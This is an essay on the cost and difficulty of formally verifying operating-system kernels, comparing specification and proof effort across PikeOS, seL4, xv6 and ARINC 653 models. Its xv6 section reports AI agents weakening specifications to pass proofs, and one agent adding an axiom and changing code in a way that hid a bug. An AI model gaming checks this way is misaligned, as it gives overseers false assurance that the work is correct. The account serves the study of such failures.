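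Shared data makes this harder. PikeOS consists largely of small functions that work on the same data structures, and their contracts depend on invariants, which are statements that must hold before and after every operation. For example, a kernel might keep a queue of ready threads for each priority. The obvious invariant is that every ready thread is in the queue for its priority. A function called insert wakes a sleeping thread and puts it in its queue. It also calls another function, highest, to find the most urgent ready thread. The invariant is a precondition in both functions' contracts.

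The engineer then comes to a function that changes a thread's priority. It takes the thread out of its old queue, changes the priority and calls insert. When it calls insert, the thread is ready but in no queue, so the invariant is false and the call violates insert's precondition. The engineer can weaken that precondition to "every ready thread except this one is in its queue". But insert calls highest, whose precondition is still the full invariant, so that precondition has to be weakened too. Then highest might miss the thread that is in no queue, so its postcondition also becomes weaker. Proofs elsewhere in the kernel that relied on the old postcondition may now fail, so the engineer has to settle all these contracts together.

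VCC's error messages concerned only the function it was checking, so they were little help with such conflicts. Baumann and colleagues considered adding a second tool, LLBMC, that needs no auxiliary annotations. It inserts the code of called functions in place of their contracts and follows each loop for a limited number of iterations. If it finds a violation, it gives the engineer a concrete run of the program that produces it. It cannot replace the proof, because an error might appear only in a later iteration.

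The developers of seL4 had the same difficulty with shared data. In a shorter account from 2010, they explain that an invariant about the scheduler's queues takes a lot of work to prove because they have to show that no pointer operation anywhere in the kernel can break it.

### Five lines of annotation per line of code

The PikeOS memory manager hands out pages of kernel memory to the threads of a partition. Baumann, Bormer and colleagues verified it in *Proving Memory Separation in a Microkernel by Code Level Verification*. Their main difficulty was translating separation into VCC's annotation language, and proving that the code worked correctly was less of a problem.

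They wanted to show that the kernel preserves the initial division of memory and that each thread accesses only its own partition's memory. This was infeasible to write directly as an annotation, so they replaced it with three statements about the memory manager:

- It hands out pages and takes them back correctly.
- A thread can allocate or free only memory that belongs to its partition.
- No call changes which partition a piece of memory belongs to.

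The verifiers proved these statements with VCC, then derived separation from them by hand. The derivation used seven assumptions, including that the rest of the kernel keeps each thread's memory accesses within that thread's partition. The verifiers had considered noninterference and GWV but found both too fine-grained for strict separation, so the years of research on those definitions did not save them this work.

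The verifiers relied on a feature of VCC that gives every object exactly one owner and lets only the owner access it. This caused a complication when the manager turned a page into a record describing a task. The record is smaller than a page, so some bytes are left over. The code does not track them because it merges them back into the page when it frees the record. But the proof needs these bytes to have an owner, since otherwise the verifiers could not show that other partitions cannot touch them. The verifiers therefore added a pointer to the leftover bytes in the annotations only. They also had to decide whether facts about the size of these bytes belonged with the page or with the partition, and after some experimenting they chose the partition.

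Working out the ownership structure and completing the proofs took about two person-months. The prover took about three minutes per function on an ordinary computer of the time.

Parts of the memory manager had five lines of annotation for every line of code. Another Verisoft XT team worked on Microsoft's Hyper-V, a much larger system of about 100,000 lines, which needed at most three lines of annotation per line of code. A small hypervisor in the same project had a similar ratio, with about 7,700 annotation tokens (names, numbers and symbols) for 2,500 tokens of C.

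Many of these annotations help VCC find a proof rather than describe what the kernel should do. VCC cannot prove even that an integer equal to 1 exists until the engineer adds a hint, and changing the order of the annotations can make a proof fail. These hints count as annotations, although they look more like pieces of a proof. Baumann and colleagues wanted VCC to mark requirements and auxiliary annotations differently, partly because certifiers need to know exactly which requirements a proof covers.

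### What seL4 cost

Unlike PikeOS's verifiers, seL4's developers published a breakdown of their effort. They used Isabelle/HOL, in which people construct the proofs and the program checks them. According to Klein and colleagues (2009), the abstract specification took about four person-months, and a more detailed executable specification took another three. The proof took about 20 person-years, with nine going into general tools and libraries and eleven into the proof of seL4 itself. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the whole project, including design and programming, at about 25 person-years.

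Seven person-months is about 5 percent of the combined effort for the specifications and the seL4-specific proof, but it leaves out much of the work behind the executable specification. The team generated that specification automatically from a prototype of the kernel written in Haskell, and three of the seven person-months went into setting up the translator. The prototype took about two person-years, including design, documentation and testing. If all of that counts as specification, the share rises to about 19 percent.

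The seL4 team proved more than 150 invariants about the kernel. Some are simple, for instance that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. The hardest concern how seL4's own algorithms work, and these took most of the proof effort.

One group of invariants is about reusing memory. Before seL4 reuses a region, it must be certain that nothing still refers to the objects there. Searching the whole system would be slow, so the kernel makes one quick check. It keeps a tree that records which capabilities come from which others, and it looks at whether the capability for the region has any descendants. The reasoning behind this check, somewhat simplified, is:

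- If an object contains references to other objects, some capability points to it.
- Any capability that points to an object in the region is a descendant of the region's capability.
- If an object x refers to an object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x.

If the region's capability has no descendants, no capability points to any object in the region, so those objects contain no references. Nothing else can refer to them, because they would then contain references leading back. The quick check is therefore enough, but the team had to prove that every kernel operation preserves all these invariants.

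### Are invariants specification or proof?

The seL4 proof has two main steps. Showing that the executable specification refines the abstract one took eight person-years, and showing that the C code refines the executable specification took just under three. About 80 percent of the effort on the first step, or 6.4 person-years, went into establishing invariants.

Specification accounts for about 5 percent of the effort if the invariants count as part of the proof, as calculated above, and about 60 percent if they count as part of the specification, even without the Haskell prototype. The 60 percent figure is too high for specification alone, because the 6.4 person-years spent on the invariants include proving them as well as stating them, and the published figures do not separate the two.

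Most of the apparent conflict between the two projects comes from how they classify invariants and contracts. Baumann and colleagues count them as specification, while seL4's developers count them as part of the proof effort. The tools add to this difference. In VCC, people can contribute only annotations, so almost everything they do looks like specification. In Isabelle, they also write the steps of the proof. Baumann and colleagues suggest that VCC could need fewer annotations if users guided the prover interactively. Some of what they call specification would then become proof, though no one would have learned more about the kernel.

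Invariants also affect how much work later changes take. When seL4's developers added a system call that combined a few existing ones, designing and implementing it took a day and updating the proof took less than a week. They later added reply capabilities, which a program can use only once, to answer a message. This changed less than 5 percent of the code, but it violated invariants about how capabilities behave. Repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort.

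### Figures from other kernels

Zhao and colleagues looked for the cost of twelve verification efforts and found figures for only four. PikeOS is not among them.

| System | What its verifiers proved | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED, a kernel for an embedded device | data separation and temporal separation | 368 | not reported | 11 weeks |
| XtratuM | information flow security | 6,000 | not reported | 12 person-months |
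| Model of the ARINC 653 standard | information flow security | 1,000 | 7,000 | 8 person-months |
| seL4, information flow only | information flow security | 4,970 | 27,756 | 51 person-months |

These figures do not show which kernel was easiest to verify, and Zhao and colleagues say there are too few figures for a clear comparison. The projects proved different things, and to different depths. ED has only about 3,000 lines of code, and the 2009 seL4 paper notes that ED's verifiers proved data separation without a machine-checked proof directly about the C code. The ARINC 653 project verified a model of a standard, so it had no code to verify. More importantly, none of the figures separates the time spent stating properties from the time spent proving them.

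The survey's figure of 4,970 lines of specification for seL4 is misleading. It probably refers to the kernel's abstract specification, which was almost the same length in 2009, at 4,900 lines. The team had written most of that document years before the information flow proof.

The survey's effort figure for seL4, 51 person-months, also differs from a later account. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives about 40.7 person-months for the proof of confidentiality, the part of information flow security that concerns leaks. The survey's figure may include the earlier proofs about unauthorized changes to data, which took about a fifth as much effort.

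Of the 40.7 person-months, 20.4 went into the confidentiality proof and 1.8 into a new scheduler. The remaining 18.5, nearly half, went into making the abstract specification deterministic and repairing the existing proofs. The team already had a complete, proved specification, but it deliberately left some choices open, such as which ready thread runs next. That is fine for proving that the code does something the specification allows. In a confidentiality proof, though, an open choice can hide a leak, because the code might make the choice in a way that depends on a secret.

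### Larger statements and longer proofs

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, summarize three studies of how size and effort are related in seL4:

- *Specification and code.* For individual system calls, the length of the abstract specification rises in proportion to the length of the C code, with a correlation of 0.92. A standard measure of functionality, which the researchers based on the user manual, hardly correlated with code size at all.
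- *Proof and effort.* The number of lines of proof rises in proportion to the person-weeks that people spent. Size accounts for about 91 percent of the variation in effort between parts of the project.
- *Statement and proof.* The length of a proof rises with the square of the size of the statement, measured by the number of distinct definitions in it. A statement twice as large needs a proof about four times as long.

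Together, these results suggest that proof effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If so, doubling the size of a kernel would double the length of its specification but quadruple the work of proving it by hand. Proof would therefore take a larger share of the hours on larger systems.

The studies are too weak to establish this. They measured different things: system calls, parts of the project and individual lemmas (intermediate theorems). The squared relationship is also much weaker in most cases unless the researchers leave out definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. Nobody can be sure which definitions those are until the proof exists, though Klein and colleagues think an experienced engineer could make a good guess. A later study of about 200 collections of proofs found a good fit in only about 50, most of them about software.

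A statement's size is also a poor measure of how hard it was to find, since a one-line invariant may take weeks of failed attempts.

### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

People who call specification the bottleneck might mean that it takes the most hours, that tools help with it least, or that too few people know how to do it.

In seL4, specifying what the kernel should do took far less time than the proof, even counting the whole Haskell prototype. In that sense of specification, the hours do not support the claim that it is the bottleneck. Specification could account for most of the hours only if it also includes finding the invariants. Even then, its share is unknown, because the figures combine the time spent finding invariants with the time spent proving them.

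There is better evidence that tools help least with specification. In the late 1970s, UCLA Secure Unix, an attempt to verify an operating system, completed 90 percent of its specification but only 20 percent of its proofs in five person-years, so proving was clearly the slower part then. Thirty years later, VCC could check a function of the PikeOS memory manager in minutes, but it offered little help in finding the right contracts and almost none when several contracts conflicted. This is close to what Baumann and colleagues meant by a new bottleneck. However, that is one team's judgement of one kind of tool, and people using Isabelle still did much of the proving themselves.

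It is plausible that scarce expertise makes specification the bottleneck, but nobody in these projects measured this. Writing invariants for a kernel takes someone who understands both the kernel and the proof tool. Baumann and colleagues needed information from PikeOS's developers that was missing from the documentation, and seL4's verifiers depended on being able to discuss changes with the designers. But building a large proof in Isabelle also takes rare skills, so a shortage of experts would slow proof as well as specification.

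The experiment in *OSVBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what this expertise involves. The researchers asked twelve language models to write specifications for individual system calls of a research kernel, Hyperkernel. The best model got 55 percent right, and the models tested without worked examples got none right. These models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, so the help the researchers had to provide is more interesting than the scores. They wrote several descriptions of each system call by hand and chose the clearest. They also listed the assumptions that kernel verifiers usually leave unstated and supplied the kernel-wide invariants themselves. If the models had written the invariants too, a successful check might only have meant that the invariants were too weak to expose a mistake.

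### Writing a specification once and using it again

Zhao and colleagues' main remedy is to reuse specifications. All separation kernels need roughly the same properties, so researchers could write one generic specification and developers could refine it into particular kernels. Verbeek and colleagues attempted this with CISK, a reusable kernel model.

The survey lists several gaps that researchers would have to fill first. They have agreed on noninterference and GWV for information flow, but they have no comparable properties for temporal separation. They also do not know exactly how temporal separation relates to the separation of memory, although partitions that share resources can affect each other's scheduling. A generic specification must also be easy to adapt, or each new kernel will need extensive repairs to the proofs. seL4's developers, for example, spent 18.5 person-months making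 their specification deterministic and repairing proofs.

Reuse can also help within a project. While verifying the PikeOS memory manager, Baumann, Bormer and colleagues noticed that functions for allocating different kinds of objects needed almost the same annotations, so they turned the repeated parts into templates. They expected the ownership structure to make the next component easier to verify, but had no data to confirm this.

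The developers of seL4 estimated that verifying a similar new kernel would take six person-years, compared with eleven for seL4. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) report in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* that the correctness proof cost $362 per line of code and the security proofs another $78, and they expected a similar project to cost about half as much. Both forecasts come from people who were developing or selling such kernels. Potts and colleagues compare their costs with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional high-level certification, for which the 2009 seL4 paper gave a figure of $10,000.

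A generic specification helps most with the separation property and the upper layers of the abstract model. It cannot supply invariants about how a particular kernel arranges its queues or tracks leftover bytes in a page, because those depend on the code. Developers can make these invariants easier to find by designing the kernel and its proof together, as seL4's team did. Baumann and colleagues recommend this approach too, but it was too late to use it for PikeOS.

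## What remains slow when AI writes the proofs

If specification is the bottleneck, verification should remain difficult in large part even when AI writes the proofs. Nobody could test this on PikeOS or seL4, because people wrote the annotations and proofs. By 2026 AI agents could write the proofs for a whole operating-system kernel, and two researchers at MIT published a detailed account of what still took time.

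### A Unix kernel in 102 days

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long. Conversion tools generated about a fifth of those lines, and AI agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the rest. The Rocq proof checker verified the result.

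Two people completed the project, including the logical framework that the proof needed, in 102 days, or at most seven person-months of work. They spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of some rented computers. The proof of seL4, a kernel of similar size, took about 20 person-years, though the two teams proved different things.

The main theorem for xv6 limits what may appear on the console. If the user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as a message that a program failed to start. The theorem also covers several other commands, combinations of them, and files that must survive a power cut. If the user overwrites the shell program, the theorem allows any output but still requires the kernel to keep its invariants. A machine that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so the researchers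 point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds.

The theorem does not cover noninterference. One process might be able to leak data to another or observe what another is doing, so the theorem does not prove separation. It also doesn't show how long agents would need to prove separation, which took seL4's developers years of extra work.

### What the researchers designed themselves

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. The prompts totaled about 160,000 words, three times the length of their paper. Most were short requests, such as to finish the proof of a particular function. In the long ones, they made design decisions, telling an agent which abstraction to use or rejecting one it had proposed. They laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers and specifications.

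Many of these decisions were about ownership. xv6 runs on several processor cores, and the proof has to rule out harmful interference between them. The logic that Kaashoek and Zeldovich used can, like VCC, reserve a piece of memory for a single owner. For example, if several cores increment the same counter, the counter's lock owns it while the lock is free. A function that acquires the lock receives ownership of the counter, adds one, and returns ownership when it releases the lock. The proof of this function can leave out the other cores, because none of them can own the counter at the same time.

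Before anyone can write that proof, someone has to decide which lock owns which data and what must be true of the data whenever the lock is free. Agents did this poorly and needed human help, but they were good at the proofs once a function had a clear specification and the shared data had clear invariants.

Agents were also bad at introducing abstractions. Their first specifications for the file system described the contents of individual disk blocks, which made them long and fragile. When the researchers forced the agents to describe the disk in terms of files, directories and a file system tree, the specifications became much simpler, and the agents could finish proofs they had previously failed to complete.

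This is the same kind of work that Baumann and colleagues called the bottleneck on PikeOS, namely the abstract model and the auxiliary annotations. But mistakes in these parts are less dangerous than they sound, because the main theorem does not mention the specifications of individual functions. If two of these specifications conflict, the proof does not fit together and Rocq rejects it, so the researchers could audit them less carefully. Someone who wants to know exactly what the theorem means has to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and the model of the processor, but can skip the rest of the 1.6 million lines.

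### Changing an existing specification

In Kaashoek and Zeldovich's experience, changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the work. When they strengthened a system call's specification to guarantee more, or made an invariant track more information, many other files that relied on the old version had to change.

The work was particularly slow when nobody knew in advance what the specification needed to contain. The proof about "echo hello world" began with system call specifications too weak to support it. The researchers and an agent repeatedly tried the proof, found a missing fact, strengthened a specification, and repaired what depended on it. Each round took about an hour and usually revealed only one problem.

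Part of that hour is proof work, since agents have to repair old proofs and Rocq has to recheck them. Checking the entire development takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. Better agents and faster checkers would shorten each round but would not by themselves reduce the number of rounds, which depends on how early someone notices what the specification is missing.

Changes that left the specifications alone were much easier. The proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so even a small edit to the source code moves addresses and breaks proofs. The researchers moved to a new version of the kernel 26 times, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours. That update added a check to the C code, which required a specification change, but it also moved most of the kernel's addresses, so it is hard to say how much of the delay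 came from the specification. On seL4, reply capabilities had also required a lot of work because they violated existing invariants.

Agents also did well when all the statements were already written. After the proof was complete, an agent translated the entire development from Rocq to another proof checker, Lean, with far less supervision than the original had needed. The Lean version was about half as long.

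### Failed proofs as feedback on a draft

Several times an agent kept adding lemmas and case distinctions for days without getting closer to the goal. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked for a proof that the kernel can safely run any user program, the agent started to formulate theorems about every instruction the program might execute and everything its memory might contain. They trace these failures to their own incomplete understanding of the problem. Each time, they stopped the agent, threw its work away and started again with a more precise goal. The kernel's page tables, the execution of user programs, and the consistency of the file system after a crash each needed three attempts.

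They also began to use failed proofs deliberately to test rough specifications. When they were unsure about a draft, they asked an agent to prove it and expected it to fail. The attempt would get stuck at the cases the draft had overlooked, which showed them what to change. Testing a draft this way would take a great deal of work if a person had to write each attempt by hand. Making proofs easier to produce therefore makes specification easier too, so it is harder to treat the effort spent on each as separate.

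Design reviews by several agents found problems even earlier. One agent was adapting the proof of the buffer cache, which keeps copies of disk blocks in memory, to a more realistic model of how processor cores share memory. It spent about two days finding flaws in its own design and revising it. Asking it to step back and rethink did not help. The researchers then gave its design documents to a second agent, which quickly found deep problems, and to a third, which found some that the second had missed. The design went back and forth about ten times in a few hours. Meanwhile, the agents wrote the definitions, specifications and invariants in Rocq, leaving the proofs for later. The first agent then finished the buffer-cache proofs in about two hours.

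A review of this kind can reveal several problems before anyone repairs a proof, so it replaces some of the hour-long rounds. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found that the strongest models were good at keeping specifications meaningful and the overall plan on course, while weaker ones were adequate for individual proofs. Agents may therefore get better at specification as models improve.

### A crash-safety theorem that ignored the crashed disk

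Near the end of the kernel proof, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that all the projects were complete and to archive their documents. The agent replied that one was unfinished. That project's crash-safety theorem, which was supposed to show that the file system survives a power failure, was vacuous.

The theorem assumed that every reboot restored the original disk image. The theorem's disk therefore never contained a half-finished write from before the crash, and the file system had nothing to recover from. The proof was valid, but Rocq checks only that a proof establishes its statement, not whether the statement describes a real crash.

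The agents had recorded this problem in the project's design document as one point in a long list of mostly irrelevant details. The researchers had not read the whole list. They learned of the problem only because their question forced an agent to decide whether the work was finished.

Agents sometimes weakened specifications while trying to complete a proof. Early in the project, one file contained a function's specification, its proof, and the abstractions and invariants it used. Agents working in such a file often changed the specification to make the proof easier, or redefined an abstraction so that the function guaranteed less, sometimes nothing. The researchers then gave each function separate files for its specification, its machine code, its proof, and the links to the functions it calls. This made it clear to the agents which files they should not change.

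In another case, an agent verifying a file-allocation function changed the kernel's code and added an axiom. Together, these changes hid a bug the agent had not noticed. An extra axiom is fairly easy to catch because Rocq can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the project's automatic checks printed that list, but no such list exists for statements that are too weak.

### Bugs in the code and in the model of the hardware

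The work uncovered 13 bugs. Ten were in the xv6 kernel, one was in its "grep" program, and two were in the tools the proof relied on: the official RISC-V model and the software that translates it into Lean. The table lists six.

| Fault | Effect | How the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Two kernel routines wrote to the serial port without coordinating | Output could overflow the port's buffer | Each routine's proof worked alone, but the two could not both own the port |
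| The kernel changed a process's record of its parent without holding the right lock | Another core could use the record at the same time | The proof did not own the record, so it could not justify the change |
| A file write that failed halfway was missing from the disk log | Later reads could return different data | They were proving that the kernel logs every write |
| Startup code did not turn on a page-table feature | The kernel could not handle the interruptions that standard hardware then produces | The proof had to consider an interruption at every memory access |
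| The RISC-V model updated page-table entries without checking that they were still valid | One core could revive an entry that another had deleted | They could not prove an invariant about page tables |
| A request to kill process 0 marked an unused process slot | Some future process would die as soon as it started | They were writing the specification of the call |

The last bug broke none of the kernel's safety invariants. The researchers could have specified the faulty code accurately, but only by stating that killing process 0 dooms some unspecified process in the future. They found this surprising and changed the code instead. An agent asked only to prove that the code preserves its invariants would have had no reason to report the bug.

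Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 small test programs to check their environment model against an emulator, a RISC-V circuit board and a simulated processor design. They found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but their model of the disk carried out requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. After correcting the model, they had to revise the disk driver's invariant and its proofs.

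### Theorems that people had already stated

Two other teams measured how many of seL4's existing theorems AI could prove. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained a small language model to suggest the next step of an Isabelle proof. Their program tries the suggestions, repairs some that Isabelle rejects, discards proof states for which it finds a counterexample, and continues from the most promising state left. It proved 77.6 percent of the theorems in its evaluation. These theorems account for only 36.2 percent of the lines of proof, because the program did best where the original proof was short. It proved about 20 percent of the theorems whose original proof had more than ten lines.

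*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoReal-Prover, a model trained to write a whole proof at once. With up to 256 attempts per theorem, it proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67 percent) from parts of the proof that seL4's developers list as important, including 101 of 233 in the part on noninterference. The two teams chose their theorems differently, so their percentages do not show which method is better.

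Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so these scores are a low estimate of what AI can prove. The xv6 project is a better guide.

Neither experiment tested specification, because each model received a finished statement that people had already proved, and seL4's developers had written the definitions and invariants behind it. Zhang and colleagues also supplied the definitions and lemmas that the human proofs had used. On a sample of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it.

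The other experiment incidentally shows how much a correct statement matters. Among 241 theorems the program failed to prove, He and colleagues found 23 where the search had reached a state with a genuine counterexample. They think the usual reason is that the benchmark's creators lost an essential assumption when they extracted the theorem from seL4's files, leaving a version that no prover could prove.

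### Models as authors of specifications

Measuring how well models write specifications is harder than measuring how well they write proofs. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that ordinary verification tools compare a program with its specification but offer little help in judging the specification itself. If a model writes the specification, the program and the proof, a failure could come from any of the three. Researchers have tried several ways around these problems.

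OSVBench, the benchmark based on the Hyperkernel research kernel, checks a model's specifications against reference specifications. Li and colleagues made 245 tasks from 49 system calls. Each task gives the model a correct description of the call and a version of its code. The code is correct in 49 tasks and contains one to five planted bugs in the others. A verifier checks various kernels against both the model's specification and the reference. The model's specification counts as correct only if both lead to the same verdict on every kernel.

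ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro did best, getting 55 percent of the tasks right. DeepSeek-Chat got 46.5 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44.9 percent, GPT-4o 38.8 percent and OpenAI's o1 23.7 percent. In 53 of 60 comparisons, models did worse when the code contained a particular kind of bug than when it was correct, even though the description was right in both cases. Li and colleagues suggest that the bugs made the descriptions harder to understand. The models may also have copied faults from the code into the specification.

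Error messages from the verifier helped only a little. GPT-4o repaired about 15 percent of its incorrect specifications in a first round and less than 2 percent of the remaining ones in a second. *BODHI* (2026), a later project on the same tasks, attributes the low scores partly to the difference between C code, which gives instructions, and a specification, which describes results. It also attributes them to general training's poor coverage of specialized knowledge, for instance about page tables and reference counts.

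*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) avoids the need for reference specifications, which are expensive because experts have to write them. It contains 581 tasks from the programming-contest site Codeforces. An agent reads a problem in English and writes a specification for Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. The agent can run Verus on sample test cases and revise its draft. The benchmark then turns the specification into an executable program. If a problem asks for the shortest route between two towns but the specification accepts any route, a test case with a needlessly long route would expose the mistake, which a language model acting as judge might miss. *Verus-SpecGym* assumes rather than shows that specification is the bottleneck, on the grounds that agents are getting better at code and proofs.

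The strongest recent evidence that specification lags behind comes from *VeriBench*, a benchmark of 896 tasks. In each task, an agent translates a Python program into Lean, states theorems about it and proves them. The benchmark also has a curated set of theorems for each task and estimates how much of their meaning the agent's theorems cover. For Codex, Claude Code and Leanstral-v2, coverage was at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

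The overall score combines five factors, f₁ to f₅, as a geometric mean:

score = (f₁ · f₂ · f₃ · f₄ · f₅)^(1/5)

The factors in the score include whether Lean accepts the agent's file and whether its proofs are complete. With a coverage of 0.11 and perfect marks for everything else, an agent would score about 0.64 on a task. The three agents scored 0.42, 0.36 and 0.23, so specification was not their only problem. The coverage figure should also be read with some caution, because a language model estimates it and an agent could state useful theorems outside the curated set. Still, feedback from the verifier raised the overall scores by about 14 percent, while *VeriBench* found that coverage stayed at the same low level for all three agents. One would expect this if verifier feedback can show an agent that a proof is wrong but not that an important theorem is missing.

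### Whether the remaining difficulty is smaller

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification cheap enough for ordinary software. He argued that proofs suit language models because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. The challenge would then move to defining the specification and knowing that the proved properties are the ones people care about. But he considered writing a specification "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand", so he counted the change as progress.

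Specification was the slow part of the xv6 project, but all of the two researchers' work, including specification, took about seven person-months. Specification therefore cannot have been an obstacle on the scale of seL4's 20 person-years of proof.

Both people were unusually well qualified, however. They had helped to verify file systems before, and Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, so he knew what the code was supposed to do. The PikeOS verifiers had to get such information from the kernel's developers. Programmers have also agreed for decades on what Unix system calls mean. A team specifying an unfamiliar system without such conventions could find the work much harder, even with the same agents.

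Kleppmann also thought that AI could translate between formal specifications and ordinary language with a manageable risk of losing subtleties. For the crash-safety theorem, an accurate explanation in ordinary language already existed, but it did not help until someone asked a question that revealed it.

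## How a proved system can still have the wrong specification

A proof shows that a system does what its specification requires, so a mistake in the specification ends up in the proved system. Take the toy kernel with an autopilot, a maintenance log and one channel between them. Its specification could have any of four faults:

- *It is wrong.* It requires or permits something that nobody wants, for instance because the engineer wrote the channel backwards.
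- *It is incomplete.* It leaves out something that matters, such as how long operations take.
- *It is vacuous or inconsistent.* A vacuous theorem is true whatever the kernel does, for instance because it assumes a situation that never arises. Inconsistent statements contradict each other.
- *Its environment model is false.* The proof assumes hardware, tools or surrounding programs that differ from the real ones.

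The first crash-safety theorem for xv6 was vacuous because it assumed that every reboot restored the original disk. Researchers have also found the other faults in verified systems, and have found several of them in a single avionics standard.

### A one-way channel that carries signals back

ARINC 653 defines 57 services that a partitioned kernel must offer to programs. In *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels*, Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017) built a formal model of a large part of the standard in Isabelle/HOL. The model covers kernel start-up, the scheduling of partitions and of the processes inside them, partition and process management, and communication between partitions. They assumed a single processor core and services that run without interruption. The work took about 12 person-months and produced 1,240 lines of specification and 7,800 lines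 of proof.

The first version of the model followed the standard exactly, and the security proof failed. One reason was the way the standard handles full message queues. Suppose partition a may send messages to partition b through a queue, and b may not send anything to a. The standard does not allow the kernel to lose messages, so a gets an error when it tries to send and the queue is full. Malicious programs in the two partitions can use this to pass information backwards:

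1. Partition a sends messages until it gets the error.
2. Partition b either receives a message, which frees a place in the queue, or does nothing.
3. Partition a tries to send again. If it succeeds, b has received a message. If it gets the error, b has not.

Each round carries one bit from b to a. This violates local respect, the condition that an action must leave the state looking the same to every party it may not influence. The standard is wrong here, because a kernel that implements it perfectly will leak information.

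Zhao and colleagues closed the channel in their model by letting the kernel drop messages silently when a queue is full. In earlier work on the standard, they had considered two other remedies. An unlimited queue would let a partition exhaust the machine's memory, and they had already decided that a partition should not have to wait when it communicates. But dropping messages gives up a guarantee that the standard was meant to provide, and an aircraft manufacturer might reasonably accept the leak to keep that guarantee.

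Zhao and colleagues then read the source code of three kernels, the commercial VxWorks 653 and the open-source XtratuM and POK, and checked it by hand against the conditions in their proof. The table shows the six leaks they describe. Those marked "possible" depend on how someone implements or configures the kernel.

| Leak | How information gets out | Standard | VxWorks 653 | XtratuM | POK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
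| Full queues | The sender can tell when the receiver takes a message | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unchecked port numbers | A partition guesses the number of another partition's port and uses the port | yes | yes | not found | not found |
| Unchecked process numbers | A partition guesses the number of another partition's process and stops or starts it | yes | yes | not found | not found |
| Shared numbering of ports | A new port's number depends on how many ports others have created | possible | yes | not found | not found |
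| Shared numbering of processes | A new process's number depends on how many processes others have created | possible | not found | not found | not found |
| Scheduling by activity | When a partition runs depends on whether others have work to do | not found | possible | possible | not found |

The two leaks through unchecked numbers come from the standard's assumption about the environment that only the partition that created a port or process has its number. A malicious program can guess the number, so a partition that isn't allowed to send anything could send its secrets through another partition's channel.

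The researchers introduced the shared-numbering leak themselves. The standard leaves the numbering open, and their first draft numbered ports 1, 2, 3 and so on across the whole system. They noticed the leak when the proof failed. VxWorks 653 had a similar leak, although it would carry very little information in practice.

### Two halves of a standard that disagree

ARINC 653 describes much of its content twice, in prose and as pseudo-code for each service. In *Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2015) modelled both descriptions for all 57 services and tried to prove that the pseudo-code refines the prose. This produced 1,791 small theorems, and their tool proved 83 percent of them automatically. The attempt exposed six mismatches.

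Three were errors in the pseudo-code:

- If a process waits for space in a full queue and space becomes free in time, the process carries on, but its message never enters the queue.
- When a process receives a message from a buffer, the message stays in the buffer, which may therefore remain full forever.
- If someone suspends and then resumes a process that is waiting for a delayed start, the process becomes ready at once, even if the delay has not run out.

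In the other three cases, the researchers concluded that the pseudo-code was right and the prose incomplete. For example, the prose omitted the change from "dormant" to "waiting" when a process is started with a delay. The failed proofs showed that the two descriptions disagreed, but people had to decide which one to correct.

The pseudo-code counts as wrong or inconsistent depending on what the verifier takes as the specification. Someone who formalized only the pseudo-code could have proved a kernel correct even though it never removes a message from its buffer. The study covered every service but did not report the leak through full queues. Its 27 safety properties concern things like process states and queue lengths, and a kernel can satisfy all of them and still leak.

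### Five hundred changes to seL4's specifications

While proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one, seL4's developers made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half related to bugs in the kernel's algorithms or design. Some operations did not check input from user programs, some had side effects that broke an invariant elsewhere, and some relied on assumptions that were too strong. The rest of the changes only made verification more convenient.

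The next step, from the executable specification to the C code, uncovered 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also turned up in testing, early use or automatic code analysis. Most of the 160 were typos, misreadings of the specification, or code that someone had forgotten to update after the specification changed. The developers found no deeper errors in the algorithms at this stage, because the C programmers had worked from a very precise specification.

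These proofs compare descriptions of the kernel with each other and with the code, but not with what users expect. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody has proved that seL4's abstract specification agrees with its reference manual. Calls that wait for another program are particularly difficult. If a program calls seL4_Recv and there is no signal to receive, it sleeps until another program calls seL4_Signal. The programmer sees one function call that eventually returns, but the kernel handles seL4_Recv and seL4_Signal separately, and any number of unrelated calls and interrupts may come between them.

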